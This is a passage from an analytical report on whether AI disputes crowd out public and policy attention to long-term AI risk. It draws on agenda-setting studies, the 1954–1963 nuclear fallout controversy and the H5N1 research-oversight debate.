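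Hoes and Gilardi also tested the opposite effect from the one at issue in disputes. They asked whether the larger, more distant risk reduces concern about immediate harms, whereas a dispute over a contract or hacking might reduce concern about the larger risk. The two effects may differ, because worries that people already hold firmly may be harder to displace than a danger they seldom think about. Researchers could use Hoes and Gilardi's published data to help test this, by comparing concern about existential risk in the group that read only about immediate harms with that in the control group.

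A second difficulty is that participants don't have to choose between risks when they rate them. They can give every risk ten out of ten, whereas an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises of the distraction argument. Most concern institutions, such as the premises that technology executives dominate policy discussions, that companies steer the debate towards future risks, and that politicians write bills about future AI. A survey of individuals can't confirm or refute these claims about what executives and legislators do. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought the release of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation.

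Hoes described the finding cautiously in a 2025 University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went further and treated the paper as proof that the distraction claim is false. That is a fair reading for personal worry, but the experiment provides no evidence about bills, budgets or hearings.

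### Competition for a place on the public agenda

Evidence of competition is stronger when researchers ask people to choose. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu argued that attention is zero-sum, so one issue can gain it only if others lose it. A network newscast ran for about 22 minutes, excluding advertisements, and had room for 12 to 15 stories. Zhu thought more channels would not help much because they add hours of news without increasing how much an audience can absorb. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, respondents named at most four or five on average.

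Zhu turned the idea into an equation for how public concern about an issue changes from one period to the next:

change in P = b × sum of (M × Q) − c × sum of (N × P)

P is the percentage of people who name the main issue as the country's most important problem, and Q is the percentage who name a rival issue. M is the number of news stories about the main issue, and N is the number about the rival. The sums run over all the rivals, and b and c measure how strongly coverage changes which issue people name. The first part of the equation represents recruitment, in which people who were worried about something else switch to the main issue because of stories about it. The second part represents defection, in which people leave the main issue because of stories about its rivals.

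In an invented example, 20 percent of people name the budget deficit and 30 percent name a war. The news carries 10 stories about the deficit and 40 about the war, and b and c are both 0.001. Deficit stories move 0.001 × 10 × 30 = 0.3 percentage points from the war to the deficit, and war stories move 0.001 × 40 × 20 = 0.8 points from the deficit to the war. Concern about the deficit therefore falls by half a point, to 19.5 percent.

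The equation also implies that when few people name an issue as the most important problem, coverage of another issue can reduce that share only slightly. If only 1 percent of people had named the deficit, the same 40 war stories would have lowered that figure by 0.04 percentage points. If the equation holds for AI, a dispute cannot much reduce the share of the public that names long-term risk, because that share is already small, though the dispute could still stop it from growing.

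Zhu tested the model on the budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, with data from June 1990 to April 1991. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three evening newscasts, and used 16 polls to measure public concern, interpolating for the weeks between them. The results for the deficit and the war were as he expected. Deficit news drew public concern away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war news drew it away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as American-led forces built up.

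Worry about the recession was an exception, because news about the deficit or the war increased it. Zhu's explanation was that reporters covering those issues often speculated about damage to the economy. He counted four of the six relationships between the issues as competitive, but two of those were too weak to be statistically significant. Because of the interpolation, his 48 weekly figures also contain less independent information than 48 separate measurements would. Zhu himself warned that patterns in totals might not hold for individuals.

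Zhu's earlier test covered only three issues over ten months, but a later study used far more data. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) analysed Gallup's "most important problem" polls from 1958 to 2020. They found that public issues mostly compete, and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over time. Competition was more common among issues of material security, and cooperation among issues that reflect "postmaterialist" values such as self-expression and quality of life. It isn't obvious which group long-term AI risk belongs to, because it threatens physical survival but most people encounter it as an abstract idea.

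Part of the competition between issues in such polls comes from how the question is worded. When people can name only one problem, anyone who names a new one must drop their old answer, even if the old problem worries them as much as before. The polls are therefore good evidence of what people prioritize, but not of how much they worry about each problem.

### Unrelated news and American disaster relief

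In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting extensively but did not cover the storm. The US ambassador did not declare a disaster, so the victims received no US government relief. A year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size, and the ambassador had declared a disaster two days later.

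The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg open *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) with these two storms and then examine 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would not show whether coverage increases aid. A worse disaster is more likely to get both coverage and aid, and officials who already want to help may alert the press. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore needed something that changed a disaster's coverage but had nothing to do with how much help its victims needed.

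They used two measures of other news. The first was whether the Olympic Games took place in the days after a disaster. The second, which they called news pressure, was the number of minutes the networks gave to their top three news segments, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. News pressure rises when something big happens. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial, the top three segments took up 16 and a half minutes.

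Next, Eisensee and Strömberg searched an archive of evening newscasts for stories that named both the country and the type of disaster. The networks had covered about 10 percent of the disasters, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance had sent relief to about 20 percent. They then compared disasters that struck at busy and quiet times for news, adjusting for country, year, month and type of disaster. They also checked that disasters at busy times were no more or less deadly than the others.

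An extra 2.4 minutes on the top three segments made a disaster about 4 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 3 points less likely to receive relief. During the Olympics, the reductions were about 5 and 6 points. If other news affects relief only by displacing coverage, the 4- and 3-point reductions imply that coverage determines whether relief is given in roughly three out of four disasters that would make the news at a quiet time but not at a busy one.

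Eisensee and Strömberg's fuller estimate was that news coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. This applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a quiet day and skip on a busy one. A catastrophe such as the Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004 was certain to get relief anyway, and many small disasters would get none however quiet the news was. Across all disasters, they thought coverage was unlikely to raise the chance of relief by more than about 16 percentage points. They also found that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

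The assumption behind the division can be challenged, because a big story might distract officials directly as well as displace other news. To test this, Eisensee and Strömberg removed the third of disasters that coincided with the heaviest news pressure each year, reasoning that an official is unlikely to declare a disaster just because the news is dull. The estimate hardly changed, though it became less precise. The negative link between the Olympics and relief also remained when they left out four summer Games that had caused political trouble.

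For AI, two smaller findings in the paper may matter as much as the main one. The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered another of the same type, on a different continent, within the previous three days. Related news therefore seems to have drawn attention to disasters, even though unrelated news displaced them. The networks also strongly preferred sudden events. For every person killed by a volcano, nearly 39,000 had to die in a food shortage to get the same chance of coverage. Long-term AI risk is closer to the food shortage because on most days there is nothing to film, but a public dispute at least gives reporters an event to cover.

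Relief decisions are also unusually easy to influence. One ambassador could declare a disaster, and for most of the period the declaration released at most $25,000 initially. A law on frontier models needs drafts, votes and months of work, so a crowded news week should affect it less. A crowded week could have more effect on quick decisions by a single official, such as whether to open an inquiry.

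### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists have a version of the crowding-out argument that is about worry instead of news. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people can only worry so much, so concern about one threat falls as concern about another rises. Researchers first proposed it to explain changes in environmental concern, and some found support for it after the 2008 recession, when more people doubted that climate change was real or serious.

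The pandemic was a severe test of whether one issue drives out another. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in Britain in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Because they compared the same people's answers, any change could not be due to a different mix of respondents.

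Concern about climate change barely changed. Answers to three of four questions about its seriousness showed no significant change, and the average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly. Respondents split almost evenly on whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, but for the world as a whole, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

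Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent before the pandemic to 0.064 percent from March to August 2020, when 1.5 percent contained "covid". People were still about as worried about climate change as before, so whether the pandemic appeared to crowd out the issue depended on whether researchers measured tweets or worry.

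The survey had no control group, because everyone lived through the pandemic during those 14 months. Evensen and colleagues accept that school strikes, Australian wildfires and other climate news might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because COVID-19 affected people far more directly. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, calls the evidence for a finite pool mixed and cites studies in which worry about climate change declined during the pandemic or armed conflicts.

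Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the years since the recession. If familiar worries are harder to displace, long-term AI risk may be more vulnerable, because most people have known of it for a much shorter time. But settled concern is also hard to increase. None of the climate events they asked about, from wildfires to protests, correlated significantly with changes in how serious people thought climate change was.

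A prominent issue can also change how people see related issues. *Ascendant Public Opinion* traces how climate change came to dominate American news about the environment, and uses repeated surveys of the same people to show that their views on climate shaped their views on the environment more than the reverse. As a result, Americans became more concerned about the environment, and more divided by party over it, than they would otherwise have been. A dispute that showed people where the parties stand could have the same effect on opinion about AI.

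### What a few articles can do

Researchers usually struggle to measure how much news coverage changes what people talk about, and for how long, because editors choose stories that their readers already care about. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White spent nearly five years persuading news outlets to let them randomise coverage, and they describe the result in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017).

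King and colleagues ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. For each one, they chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or education, and two to five mostly small outlets agreed to write about a subject within it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for the outlets to publish in. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual. The researchers then compared the number of Twitter posts in the policy area between the two weeks.

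On average, the experiment added about three articles. Posts in the policy area rose by 19 percent on the first day, and the effect faded to about zero by the sixth. Over the week, people wrote about 13,000 extra posts, equal to 63 percent of an ordinary day's total or 10 percent of the week's. The increase came partly from more people posting. The balance of opinion shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles took. Effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

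The result makes spillover plausible, since a few articles on a narrow subject increased discussion of a whole policy area. But the count for that area included posts about the articles' own subject, and it did not measure whether people posted less about other things. The experiment also excluded breaking news, because outlets would not delay it for random assignment, and the researchers usually chose quiet weeks. A large dispute produces thousands of articles, and each new lawsuit or order brings more. Its effect should be larger and last longer, but the effect in the experiment faded quickly, which suggests that discussion will drop soon after the news stops.

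### What transfers to disputes about AI

None of this research replaces a direct test, and existing studies of AI opinion only come close to one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about AI, read material about its risks and answered again. It tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, but the same design would work with news of a dispute. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and argue that harms close to people's lives, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships, raise concern more effectively than extinction does. If they are right, a dispute over surveillance might increase worry about AI without increasing worry about losing control of it.

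Pollsters asked about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic during the dispute itself. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), for example, reports which side voters took. Such polls measure opinion about the dispute but don't measure its effect on concern about AI risk.

In a useful experiment, researchers would give one group an article that covers a dispute and explains long-term AI risk, a second group an article about the same dispute that leaves out the risk, and a third group an article on an unrelated subject. They would ask everyone to name the problems that most concern them, immediately and again a month later. If 2 percent of people ordinarily name AI, detecting a rise to 3 percent would take about 3,800 people in each group, by the usual standards of statistical power. The researchers would also have to allow for the many people who never see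 such news. In a late-February Morning Consult poll for the think tank ITIF (2026), 56 percent of American adults had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute.

So far, the case for crowding out is strongest for news space. A newscast has a fixed length, and Eisensee and Strömberg showed that a story can lose its place to an unrelated one. It is less certain that a dispute about AI would take space from long-term risk, because the two are related. The dispute might displace coverage of long-term risk, as the Olympics displaced other news, or it might increase interest in the subject, as an earlier earthquake made the networks more interested in the next one. Zhu found that war news raised concern about the recession when reporters explained what the war could do to the economy. This suggests that a dispute is more likely to draw attention to long-term risk if reporters explain what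 a more capable model could do.

Competition for officials' time is nearly as plausible, because committee hours are scarce. The disaster study also found that officials' decisions can depend on how much room the news has for a story, at least when the decision is quick and cheap. The effect was concentrated among disasters that were borderline cases for relief, and the same probably applies to AI policy. A dispute could, for example, prevent a hearing that a chairman was only half inclined to hold.

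The evidence that issues compete is weakest for personal worry. People in Britain kept worrying about climate change while they talked about it far less, and Americans who read about extinction kept worrying about bias and jobs. A poll that found steady concern about superintelligence throughout a dispute would therefore be weak evidence that the dispute had done no harm, because newspapers and committees could still have dropped the subject.

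## Nuclear fallout and the test ban, 1954 to 1980

American newspapers and campaigners lost interest in the danger of nuclear war in the 1960s. For nine years Americans had argued about fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear explosions throw into the air. In 1963 a treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, and the argument died down. The superpowers' arsenals grew over the next 15 years, but the public gave them far less attention. If the treaty caused that decline, then settling a dispute about one harm can reduce attention to a larger, related danger.

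### How a secret test became a public controversy

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15, about 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. Because the bomb stood on a coral reef, the explosion dropped huge amounts of radioactive debris on nearby atolls. American forces evacuated more than 200 islanders, but people on Rongelap and Uterik atolls waited two days. According to a history from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bravo was the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians.

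The government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. The secret came out on March 14, when a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon*), reached port with 23 contaminated crewmen. The boat had been 14 miles outside the US Navy's "Danger Area", which the Navy had drawn to keep out spies, not to protect health. American specialists went to Japan to help, but for security reasons they would not tell the crew's doctors what the ash contained. Embassy officials asked whether any of the fishermen had Communist connections. One crewman died in September of liver ailments that the radiation may have aggravated.

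Bravo fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than the Fable order does, because it did visible harm and the public learned of it suddenly. It also led quickly to discussion of nuclear war. On March 31 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), gave reporters a misleading account of the test but acknowledged that a hydrogen bomb could "take out a city". Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement.

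The AEC ran the tests and also advised the public on their safety. When the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, the AEC and the State Department replied that the islanders had "no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects". People from Rongelap suffered severe health effects. In May 1954 the AEC's medical division warned in a private report that some of the fishermen might not recover, and officials asked the congressional committee that received the report to keep it quiet.

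Soon Americans had reason to worry about their own food. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. Strontium-90 behaves like calcium, so the body stores it in bone. The chemist Linus Pauling, the biologist Barry Commoner and other scientists warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

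The two sides disagreed mainly about very small doses. The AEC said that fallout added little to the natural radiation everyone receives from rocks and space. Its critics held that even a small dose does some harm, so a tiny risk spread over the whole world would kill many people. Suppose fallout gave each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. An official could truthfully tell a mother that her child was in almost no danger, even though Pauling would be right that 30,000 of the world's 3 billion people would die. Nobody could settle the dispute by counting victims, because doctors could not distinguish cancers caused by fallout from the millions with other causes.

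### From fallout to the treaty

Campaigners used fallout to talk about the arms race. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) introduced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement about "a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed". In May 1960 thousands attended its rally in New York, where speakers from the left and the right called for an end to the arms race. Films and novels made the same connection. In *On the Beach*, Australians wait for the fallout from a nuclear war to reach and kill them. Officials in the Eisenhower administration worried that the film's "strong emotional appeal" might lead audiences towards "radical solutions".

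A temporary halt to nuclear testing began in 1958, and by late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue it. But Boyer notes that opposition to testing fell when relations with the Soviet Union worsened and grew when they improved. People who expected a war could reasonably want better weapons, so greater fear of war, the larger danger, sometimes weakened the campaign against testing.

Both superpowers resumed testing in 1961. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The journalist I. F. Stone, usually a sceptic, wrote that "peace has broken out". The US Senate approved the treaty on September 24. Underground tests remained legal, largely because the two governments could not agree on the inspections that a complete ban would require.

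The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China stayed outside it and continued to test in the air. It did little to limit the weapons. The physicist Bernard Feld concluded in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". American engineers developed missiles that could each carry up to 16 warheads and send them to separate targets. According to Boyer, the United States also conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, but this is weaker evidence because the earlier period included almost three years without any tests.

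Public attention to nuclear weapons fell quickly after 1963. American magazines had published many more articles about them from 1954 onwards, but the number then dropped sharply. In January 1964 the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that the public had turned to other things. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded that spring after only 25 came to its convention.

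### What the polls measured

Boyer's best-known figures come from polls about the country's most urgent problem. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war. In 1965 only 16 percent did, and the answer soon disappeared from the list. He cites a different book for each figure, so the questions may have differed and the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the share fell. When Gallup asked people in 1969 to name the two or three most important problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent nuclear war. Respondents could name both, so the low figure isn't just a result of allowing one answer.

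The polls that Smith (2003) collected in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* suggest that people had not stopped expecting a nuclear war. The table gives answers to two Gallup questions. Their wording varied slightly over the years, and Gallup did not ask both in the same months.

| Date | Expected a world war within five years | Thought a peaceful settlement with Russia possible |
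|---|---|---|
| August 1959 | 19% | |
| October 1959 | 31% | |
| December 1959 | | 66% |
| September 1961, during the Berlin crisis | 53% | |
| January 1962 | | 53% |
| December 1962, after the missile crisis | | 61% |
| April 1963 | 24% | |
| June 1963 | | 48% |
| August 1963, after the Moscow agreement | | 44% |
| November 1964 | | 57% |
| June 1965, after escalation in Vietnam | 34% | |

At least as many people expected a world war in 1965 as in 1959, but far fewer named war as the main problem. Other issues had become more prominent, including civil rights, which 26 percent named in February 1965, according to PBS's *Despite mixed views on civil rights in 1965* (2015). Some people who said "Vietnam" may also have feared it would lead to a larger war.

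In *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, Mueller (1979) counted about 200 times since 1944 that pollsters had asked Americans whether they expected a world war, but pollsters almost stopped asking after 1963. The lack of later polls is a sign of falling attention, and it also makes the effects of that fall harder to study.

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, by the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), reviewed more than 50 studies from the four decades after Hiroshima and found that people's beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little. They thought it fairly unlikely, expected it to destroy everything, and seldom worried about it. The exception was the share who rated their own chances of survival as poor, which rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the early 1980s. As in Britain during the pandemic, public discussion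 of a danger did not track belief in it. The collapse after 1963 was mostly in campaigning, coverage and the priority that people gave the issue.

### Why attention fell

Boyer finds two popular explanations incomplete. One is "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's idea that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face. The other is the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both were present throughout the Cold War, so neither can explain why attention was high in 1960 and low in 1970. Boyer instead proposes five explanations based on things that changed.

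The first is that the risk seemed smaller. The test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreements to limit missiles in 1972 gave an impression of progress. Boyer accepts that this impression was partly reasonable, because relations with Moscow had improved even though the arsenals were growing.

The danger also became harder to see once tests went underground, because there were no mushroom clouds to film and much less new strontium in the milk. Novels and films about nuclear war became rare, which reduced attention further. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap electricity and medical breakthroughs, and Boyer thinks these hopeful images partly displaced the frightening ones.

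His fourth cause is the growth of a closed profession of nuclear strategists, whose theories few outsiders could follow. From the mid-1960s the government publicly endorsed deterrence, the idea that each side's ability to destroy the other would keep either from attacking. People who accepted this could believe that a large arsenal made them safer.

The last cause is Vietnam, together with the rise of a new student left. Vietnam is the clearest case of crowding out, and the minutes of SANE's board record it. In July 1966 disarmament, testing and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on an agenda that otherwise dealt with Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that Vietnam "must receive the major emphasis until the war is ended". SANE's director wrote that he would much rather work on disarmament, and asked, "But is there any choice?" In 1969 the organisation dropped the word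 "Nuclear" from its name. A claim of crowding out assumes that people would otherwise have spent the time on the larger danger, which is certain for SANE's leaders but very hard to establish for legislators or the public.

But Vietnam came too late to explain the start of the decline, because the major American escalation began in February 1965, more than a year after the *Bulletin*'s editor noticed the change. A few campaigners did switch earlier, including a student group in Wisconsin that stopped campaigning on nuclear weapons in autumn 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds a simpler explanation, that some activists were exhausted after a decade of work.

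There is direct evidence that the treaty reassured at least one important group, Students for a Democratic Society, the leading organisation of the new student left. In a manifesto issued soon after the treaty's announcement, the group cited the agreement as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war, and concluded that radicals should concentrate on smaller wars and American power abroad. Many members had come from the campaign against testing. They still thought nuclear war would be terrible, but they now trusted the government to prevent it.

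### The missile crisis as a rival explanation

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The public part of the crisis lasted a week. In two Illinois communities that researchers had surveyed the previous spring, the share of people who had recently thought about "the atomic bomb or fallout" rose from 28 to 65 percent. The share fell for almost every other subject, including money and health. The confrontation therefore drew attention to the larger danger and away from unrelated concerns. Interest in Cuba itself soon faded. In November 1962, 31 percent of the answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem concerned Cuba, but by the following September only 3 percent did.

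The crisis may have produced the relief that Boyer partly attributes to the treaty. As it was ending, 45 percent of people surveyed in Illinois thought Cuba had made war less likely, while 28 percent thought it had made war more likely. By April 1963, three months before the Moscow agreement, the share of people expecting war was less than half what it had been in September 1961. People were more optimistic about a settlement with Russia in December 1962 than in August 1963, when the treaty was new. On these measures, the treaty brought no extra relief. But the relief may have begun before the crisis, since the share of Americans who saw "much danger" of world war had already fallen from 49 percent in summer 1961 to 37 percent in June 1962.

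The crisis also helps explain the treaty. Mueller describes a fundamental change in Soviet-American relations in the year after the crisis. The campaign against fallout had existed for years without producing an agreement, even when 77 percent of Americans supported a halt to testing. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of more than 500 opinion surveys, concludes that support of 70 to 79 percent makes the political system act. The failure to reach an agreement earlier counts somewhat against that conclusion, though support may have dropped by 1961, since opposition to testing weakened whenever tension rose.

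The most plausible account is that the missile crisis made an agreement possible and the fallout controversy largely determined what it covered. The two governments could have begun with limits on missiles or bombers, but they banned tests in the air. The long argument over fallout had made a test ban familiar and popular, so it was ready when relations improved, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

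### Did fallout help or hurt?

On a favourable reading, fallout kept nuclear weapons on the political agenda for nearly a decade. Few people could do anything about Soviet missiles, but parents could ask whether milk was contaminated, and organisations that began by campaigning against testing went on to demand disarmament. David Meyer, who studies protest movements, calls the occasions when activists pushed nuclear weapons into mainstream politics "modest wins". However, fallout was never the only thing drawing attention to nuclear weapons. The Berlin crisis, school air-raid drills and the 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet that the Kennedy administration distributed would have frightened people without it.

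The less favourable reading is that the campaign tied concern about nuclear war to a harm that governments could remove while keeping the weapons. This is a delayed form of narrowing, in which the smaller issue helps the larger one until somebody solves the smaller one. The timing and the students' manifesto both fit this reading. But the treaty's limits did not come only from the campaign's emphasis on health, since the disagreement over underground inspections would have remained even if campaigners had talked only about war.

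The evidence supports the favourable reading for the years before 1963 and a modified version of the other reading for the years after. The treaty probably reduced attention more by ending the regular supply of news than by persuading the public that war was unlikely. Reporters had covered each atmospheric test and scientists had measured its fallout, but warheads sitting in silos gave them nothing new to report or measure. Campaigners who might have found another way to keep the subject in public view then turned to opposing the Vietnam War. It is impossible to say how much attention would have declined without the treaty, because the treaty, the thaw in relations and the first protests over Vietnam came within about a year of one another.

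Low public attention also did not stop negotiations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 limits on missiles and missile defences both date from the quiet years, which gives some support to Leicht's view that precise agreements don't need strong public concern. Boyer would answer that the terms reflect the lack of public attention. The 1972 agreements limited missile launchers for five years but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. By the time public activism revived around the end of the 1970s, as Downs's issue-attention cycle allows, those warheads were in service.

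The fallout dispute differs from a dispute between an AI company and a government in several ways. In the 1950s the government created the hazard, controlled much of the evidence and told the public not to worry, while its critics were mostly scientists with no commercial interest. In June 2026 the government called a model dangerous, and the company that sold it disagreed. Independent laboratories could measure strontium-90 in milk, but outsiders often depend on an AI lab for information about its unreleased models. The nuclear tests also continued for years, whereas the Fable order lasted less than three weeks. The most important difference is that Hiroshima had already shown what a nuclear weapon could do. Fallout campaigners had to draw attention to a danger people already believed in, while anyone who uses an AI dispute to warn about superintelligence must first persuade many listeners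 that the danger exists.

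## The bird flu papers and research on dangerous pathogens, 2011 to 2025

The test ban dealt with fallout but left the warheads in place. A later dispute, over two scientific papers on bird flu, led to rules much broader than its original subject. It began in 2011 as an argument about whether two journals should print certain details. Within six years the US government had a review process for a whole class of experiments that might start a pandemic. The larger danger here is that research causes a pandemic, if a pathogen escapes from a laboratory or somebody misuses the results. Specialists call protection against accidents biosafety and protection against theft and misuse biosecurity.

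### Two papers and a request to leave things out

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That September, the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had reached similar results. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the US government had funded both projects and that the two teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

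Before publication, officials asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts with no power to block publication. On December 20, the National Institutes of Health announced the board's recommendation in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed and passed on the non-binding request.

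In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They extended the pause several times and did not end it until January 2013. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) traces American policy from the start of the pause and notes that the researchers defended their work as safe and important while acknowledging an "intense public debate".

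The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised versions of the papers. Its members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions (NSABB, 2012). They thought the revised papers would not immediately enable harm, and new evidence suggested that knowing specific mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. Both papers appeared that year, including the details that some people had wanted to withhold.

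### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also faced restrictions from his own government. In March 2012, the Dutch health minister said that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union (CIDRAP, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*). According to slides published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), the American debate had surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as the only instrument they had. The US government similarly turned to export controls on an AI model in June 2026.

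Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it in April. *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to overturn the principle that scientists need an export licence to publish, and lost in September 2013. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, though UNODA and Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) give dates three weeks apart. The appeal judges held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for his licence and received it. They did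 not say whether the government had been right, so the general question was still open after three years of litigation over one paper.

### Rules for one virus, then for a class

In 2007 the NSABB had already defined "dual-use research of concern" as legitimate research whose results others could directly misuse to threaten health, farming or the environment, and had recommended that the government review it. The government issued no general policy for almost five years, until March 29, 2012, a little over three months after the board's request to the journals.

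The policy told federal agencies to look for projects involving any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, if scientists had reason to expect at least one of seven effects, such as making the pathogen spread more easily. If a project also met the 2007 definition, the agency had to either weigh its risks and benefits and review a plan to reduce the risks, or refuse to fund it.

Accounts differ on how much the dispute influenced the policy. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) lists it among the policies "stimulated by the controversy". Epstein thinks the policy revived the board's old recommendation and did not address the controversy directly. NIH had said in December 2011 that an oversight policy was being prepared, but not when the work began. These accounts are compatible. The policy's content was older than the dispute, but the dispute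 best explains why the government acted in 2012 and not in 2009. The board also said that the "newly released" policy had informed its vote on the papers, although Epstein places the release shortly after the meeting. If the board's version is right, the promise of general rules made it easier for the board to support publishing the two papers.

The table lists the main steps and the event that did most to produce each one.

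| Date | Step | What it covered | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research | 15 pathogens and toxins, seven effects | The 2011 dispute, which revived a 2007 proposal |
| February 2013 | HHS review framework | H5N1 altered to spread among mammals | The 2011 dispute |
| August 2013 | Extension of the framework | H7N9, another bird flu | Human deaths in China |
| September 2014 | Duties for universities and other institutions | Same as March 2012 | The 2012 policy |
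| October 2014 | Funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or more transmissible | Laboratory accidents, with a target set by the 2011 dispute |
| January and December 2017 | New review framework | Any pathogen enhanced until it could cause a pandemic | The terms of the 2014 pause |
| December 2022 | First law on the subject | Federally funded research | Covid-19 |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | A broader class, with fewer exemptions | Covid-19 and the 2022 law |
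| May 2025 | Executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | The argument over the origin of Covid-19 |

The 2013 framework came most directly from the dispute. HHS would fund a project that might make H5N1 spread among mammals only if officials above the funding agency approved it and it met seven conditions. Epstein considers the first condition the most important: the altered virus had to be one that could arise naturally. If a virus could never arise naturally, studying it protects nobody, and it could start a pandemic only by escaping from a laboratory. All the later review frameworks followed the structure of the 2013 framework, which covered only H5N1 until an outbreak in China led HHS to add a second virus.

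### The laboratory accidents of 2014

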